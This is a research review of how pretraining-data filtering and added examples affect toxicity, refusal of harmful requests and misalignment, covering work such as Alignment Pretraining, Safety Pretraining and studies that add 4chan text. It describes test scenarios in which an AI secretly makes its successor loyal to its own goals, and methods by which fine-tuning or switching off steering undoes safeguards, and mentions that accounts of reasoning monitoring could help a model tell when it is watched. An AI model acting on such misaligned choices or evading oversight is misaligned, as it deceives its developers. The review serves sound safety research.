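*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes web pages in a similar way. A page is "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally or helpfully, as clinical guidelines for treating eating disorders do, and "toxic" if it promotes the harm, as a forum that encourages anorexia does.

GPT-4o labeled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb for hate and violence, misinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

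| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb has less than half as much toxic sexual content as the raw crawl, but almost as many toxic pages overall. Its share of pages that encourage self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting, is nearly twice as high. Such pages can be fluent and well formatted, so they pass the cleaning rules. Both cleaned datasets also have more topical pages, because they contain fewer shopping sites and more news, health and law. A filter that removed all toxic and topical pages from FineWeb would discard nearly three topical pages for every toxic one.

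These shares are estimates. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o found toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. It did worse on hate and violence (73% precision and 61% recall), largely because of pages that report a hateful statement or a violent event without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues also trained a transformer on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false alarms were also on such pages. FastText would probably do even worse, because an article that quotes a hateful speech contains the same n-grams as the speech.

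### Early experiments on toxic output

The first experiments used a broader idea of toxicity, measured with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments to estimate how likely people are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made three filtered versions of C4 by removing every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

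| Training text | Share of C4 kept | After toxic openings | After other openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering clearly reduced the tendency but came nowhere near eliminating it. Only about 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter had removed everything the classifier scored as probably toxic. The model trained on the rest still wrote something toxic after most toxic openings, presumably because a model trained to continue text also matches the tone of the opening.

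Checking the model's output worked better than filtering its training text. When Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations from the unfiltered model and had a second classifier choose among them, the figures fell to 31% and 5%. Filtering the training text also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups. Blocklists cause a similar loss. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic on average, but they often disagreed with the classifier when it still scored a continuation as toxic. The remaining toxicity may therefore be lower than the automatic scores suggest.

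Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that a toxicity filter changes a model's knowledge as well as its behaviour. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile. Removing toxic documents made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in general. Before the recognition test, the researchers trained every model on the same labelled examples, so the difference must have come from pretraining. Filtering could therefore make a model less useful to a company that wants it to moderate a forum.

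They also tested a quality filter whose positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Filtering with it raised scores on other tasks but made the models' output more toxic. In their datasets, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones, and books were the most toxic source but also a high-quality one. A developer therefore can't assume that a quality filter will also remove toxic text.

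### Adding toxic text to make it easier to suppress

These early studies tested base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. Most people now use models that have also had post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in pretraining might make toxic behaviour easier to correct afterwards.

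Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Research suggests that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. For concepts with directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, they define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

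If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along some other concept, which may damage an unrelated ability. In a very small artificial network, the researchers found that rare patterns were more entangled than common ones and became less entangled as they appeared more often in the training data. A model trained on little toxic text may likewise have no direction for toxicity that is clearly separate from other concepts.

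To test this on language, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic statements slightly better in a model trained with 4chan posts than in one trained without them.

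They then tried several corrections. Steering finds the direction for toxicity in 30 of the model's attention heads and shifts their activity away from it as the model generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares a model trained without 4chan posts to one trained with 10%, on two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic text.

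| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

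The toxic text made the model worse without correction, as expected from the earlier studies, but after any of the corrections, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained without it. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text was toxic. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic, but stayed less toxic than the one trained without 4chan.

The strong-steering figures exaggerate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering damaged that model more. Its loss on ordinary web text rose to 3.23, against 2.88 for the other model. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the other, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model scores lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Unequal damage is less likely to explain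 the DPO result, since the two models' losses differed by only 0.02.

The benefit also depends on steering staying on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch steering off, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two models. For a developer that controls its own servers, Li and colleagues make a reasonable case against removing every toxic page. But a training mixture that is 10% 4chan is extreme. Mendu and colleagues found toxic content in about 4% of raw Common Crawl pages, so a developer might get some of the benefit by filtering less.

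### Filtering and the habit of refusing

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examined models' willingness to help with harmful requests, which is a different tendency from rudeness. The researchers scored web pages for safety from 0, the safest, to 5, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared when the researchers trained them a little further on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. This extra training made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

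After this extra training, the model pretrained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

That may be right, but a filter that keeps only the safest pages probably removes a lot of topical text, such as history and health advice, along with anything toxic. The comparison didn't include a milder filter that removes only pages with scores of 4 and 5, so it can't show whether removing only the worst pages would also have made the model more compliant.

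Adding text had larger effects. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Compliance fell to 33.6% with these rewritten pages, to 25.1% with added dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages, and to 20.0% with added moral lessons drawn from the same material. The full method also inserts warning tags into unsafe passages during pretraining and steers the finished model away from continuations in which a tag becomes likely. It lowered compliance to 8.4%.

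The dialogues directly teach the behaviour that the test measures. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the thousands of examples of refusing, and might have appeared even if the model had never read about the harms.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested more directly whether a model can learn unsafe behaviour from safe text. They invented a world of drugs and their effects, and wrote training text that stated the links in two directions. They classed "Drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because a patient may need to know about side effects. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" was classed as unsafe because it could help someone who wants to cause heart failure. They then pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this text and taught each model to refuse harmful requests.

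The model could still give harmful answers after every unsafe statement was removed from its training data. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, so that it could not begin with a refusal, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% after further training on harmless examples. The model had read that drug B leads to heart failure, and had learned from harmless cases how to reverse such a statement. Rewriting the unsafe statements as warnings instead of removing them gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%.

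In this small world, removing every mention of a harmful effect, in either direction, brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Removing only the text with a harmful purpose still left the model able to work out the answers.

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes leaving the ordinary text in place and inserting a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so. The model learns to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop after an unsafe verdict. In the invented world, this lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without reducing accuracy. It also worked in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, as long as the developer controlled any later training and the format of the prompts. When users had full control, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless training, and from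 7.0% to 79.5% after training on harmful examples.

### What a model learns from text about AI

A crawl also contains a lot of writing about AI, including descriptions of films about murderous robots and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to act, it might act that way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Alignment Pretraining*. A misaligned AI is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

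The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DataComp-LM's web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the filtered model, they removed writing about AI from both stages and replaced it with other pages from the same data. They trained two other models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations, misbehaving in one model's set and behaving well in the other's. They trained another model on the filtered text plus the documents about good behaviour.

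The test consists of 4,174 questions that each offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. About two thirds of the questions came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching synthetic documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. After post-training, the test prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

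| Training text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AIs | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

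Filtering lowered misalignment on the article questions by 14 points, and about 6 points of that reduction remained after post-training. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 points, of which 24 remained. Once the good examples were in the data, filtering made little further difference. The good examples also worked when the researchers added 500 million tokens of them in only the last 1% of training, which gave a misalignment rate of 9.4% after post-training.

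However, the comparison between adding and removing documents was uneven, because the added documents were tailored to the test, with about 2,800 for each article question, while the filter removed all kinds of writing about AI. What the models learned did carry over to the textbook questions, which described new scenarios but had the same form. Stories about virtuous AIs, which resembled the test less, worked much less well.

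The filter also doesn't seem to have improved the model's character. The filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on questions about psychopathy and similar traits. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

Post-training may also matter more than tests of these models can show. OLMo 2 had no such documents added to its pretraining data, yet it chose the misaligned action on only 7.7% of the article questions under the same prompt. It differs from the test models in many other ways, but a model can evidently score well without those documents.

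The model trained on misbehaving AIs improved so much in post-training that it ended up behaving better than the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan result, and the researchers suggest the same explanation, that a tendency is easier to correct if the model has learned it clearly. But when they added the same kind of documents only in midtraining or later, the rate after post-training was about 42%, worse than for the unfiltered model. So bad examples may help only if they come early, or the first result may be an accident of a single training run.

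Further training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming left the models' misalignment rates roughly where they were after post-training. But training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four main models broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data.

### Keywords or fastText?

*Alignment Pretraining* filtered documents by keyword. The filter removed any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer". It also removed any document that contained, anywhere in the text, both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from lists that included "kills", "dangerous" and "goals". The researchers designed the filter to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of writing about misaligned AI while removing less than 10% of the data, and it removed 9.3% of the pretraining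 text.

Such a list must produce many false alarms. "Transformer" also appears on pages about electrical equipment, and a page about a school's robotics team may mention scoring goals. Long documents are especially likely to contain a matching pair by chance.

A fastText topic filter would tend to make the opposite mistake and keep text about AI that should be removed. If a developer trained it on essays and stories about AI, it would give a high score to a similar essay and a low score to a long television guide that mentions HAL 9000 once. It would also rank the pages, so the developer could train models with the top 2%, 5% and 10% removed and compare them. But it would probably miss a two-page discussion of deceptive AI inside a long interview, because the rest of the interview would dilute the score. The keyword list was probably the better choice for the researchers, who wanted to know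 what happens when a model has read almost nothing about AI.

FastText would be poorly suited to removing only the bad examples, because a story in which a robot considers deceiving its owner and decides against it uses much the same words as one in which the robot goes ahead. Many of the documents that lowered misalignment described an AI that weighs a bad action and rejects it, so a filter that removed them along with the bad examples might do more harm than good. A second classifier that reads whole passages could tell these stories apart, but nobody has yet tested such a filter on this kind of text.

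### Knowledge against tendencies

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not protect a model durably, unlike removing a whole scientific field. They cite *Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

There is a plausible reason for such a difference. Suppose that a dangerous procedure has ten details and that each has eight plausible values. Someone who wants a model to learn the right combination has to supply

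10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits

of information, and has to find a source for it. Whether to comply with a request is closer to a single bit, because the model can already write both kinds of answer. A few examples may be enough to change its choice. *Beyond Safe Data* cites research by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, by comparison, withstood retraining on some 300 million tokens.

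But filtering did limit tendencies in some of the cited studies. In the 4chan experiment, the model trained without toxic text was less toxic until the researchers applied a correction. Welbl and colleagues halved the rate of toxic continuations after toxic openings, though they had to discard most of their data. Filtering out text about AI also reduced misaligned choices, and part of the reduction remained after post-training. Still, these studies support the claim that adding examples or correcting the model afterwards usually changes a tendency more than removing text does.

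The studies also measured durability differently. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the subject they had removed, while Maini and colleagues retrained theirs on mathematics. A fair comparison would filter a subject from one model's training data and a tendency from another's, then retrain both models on the same amount of the removed text. It would also have to separate tendencies from the knowledge they depend on, because Longpre and colleagues found that a toxicity filter affects both.

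Some text about AI matters mainly for the knowledge it contains. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. They think filtering out these accounts might help, alongside adding examples of good behaviour. Because the accounts are technical and fairly specific, experiments on removing biology text may be a better guide to how such a filter would work than experiments on removing toxic text.
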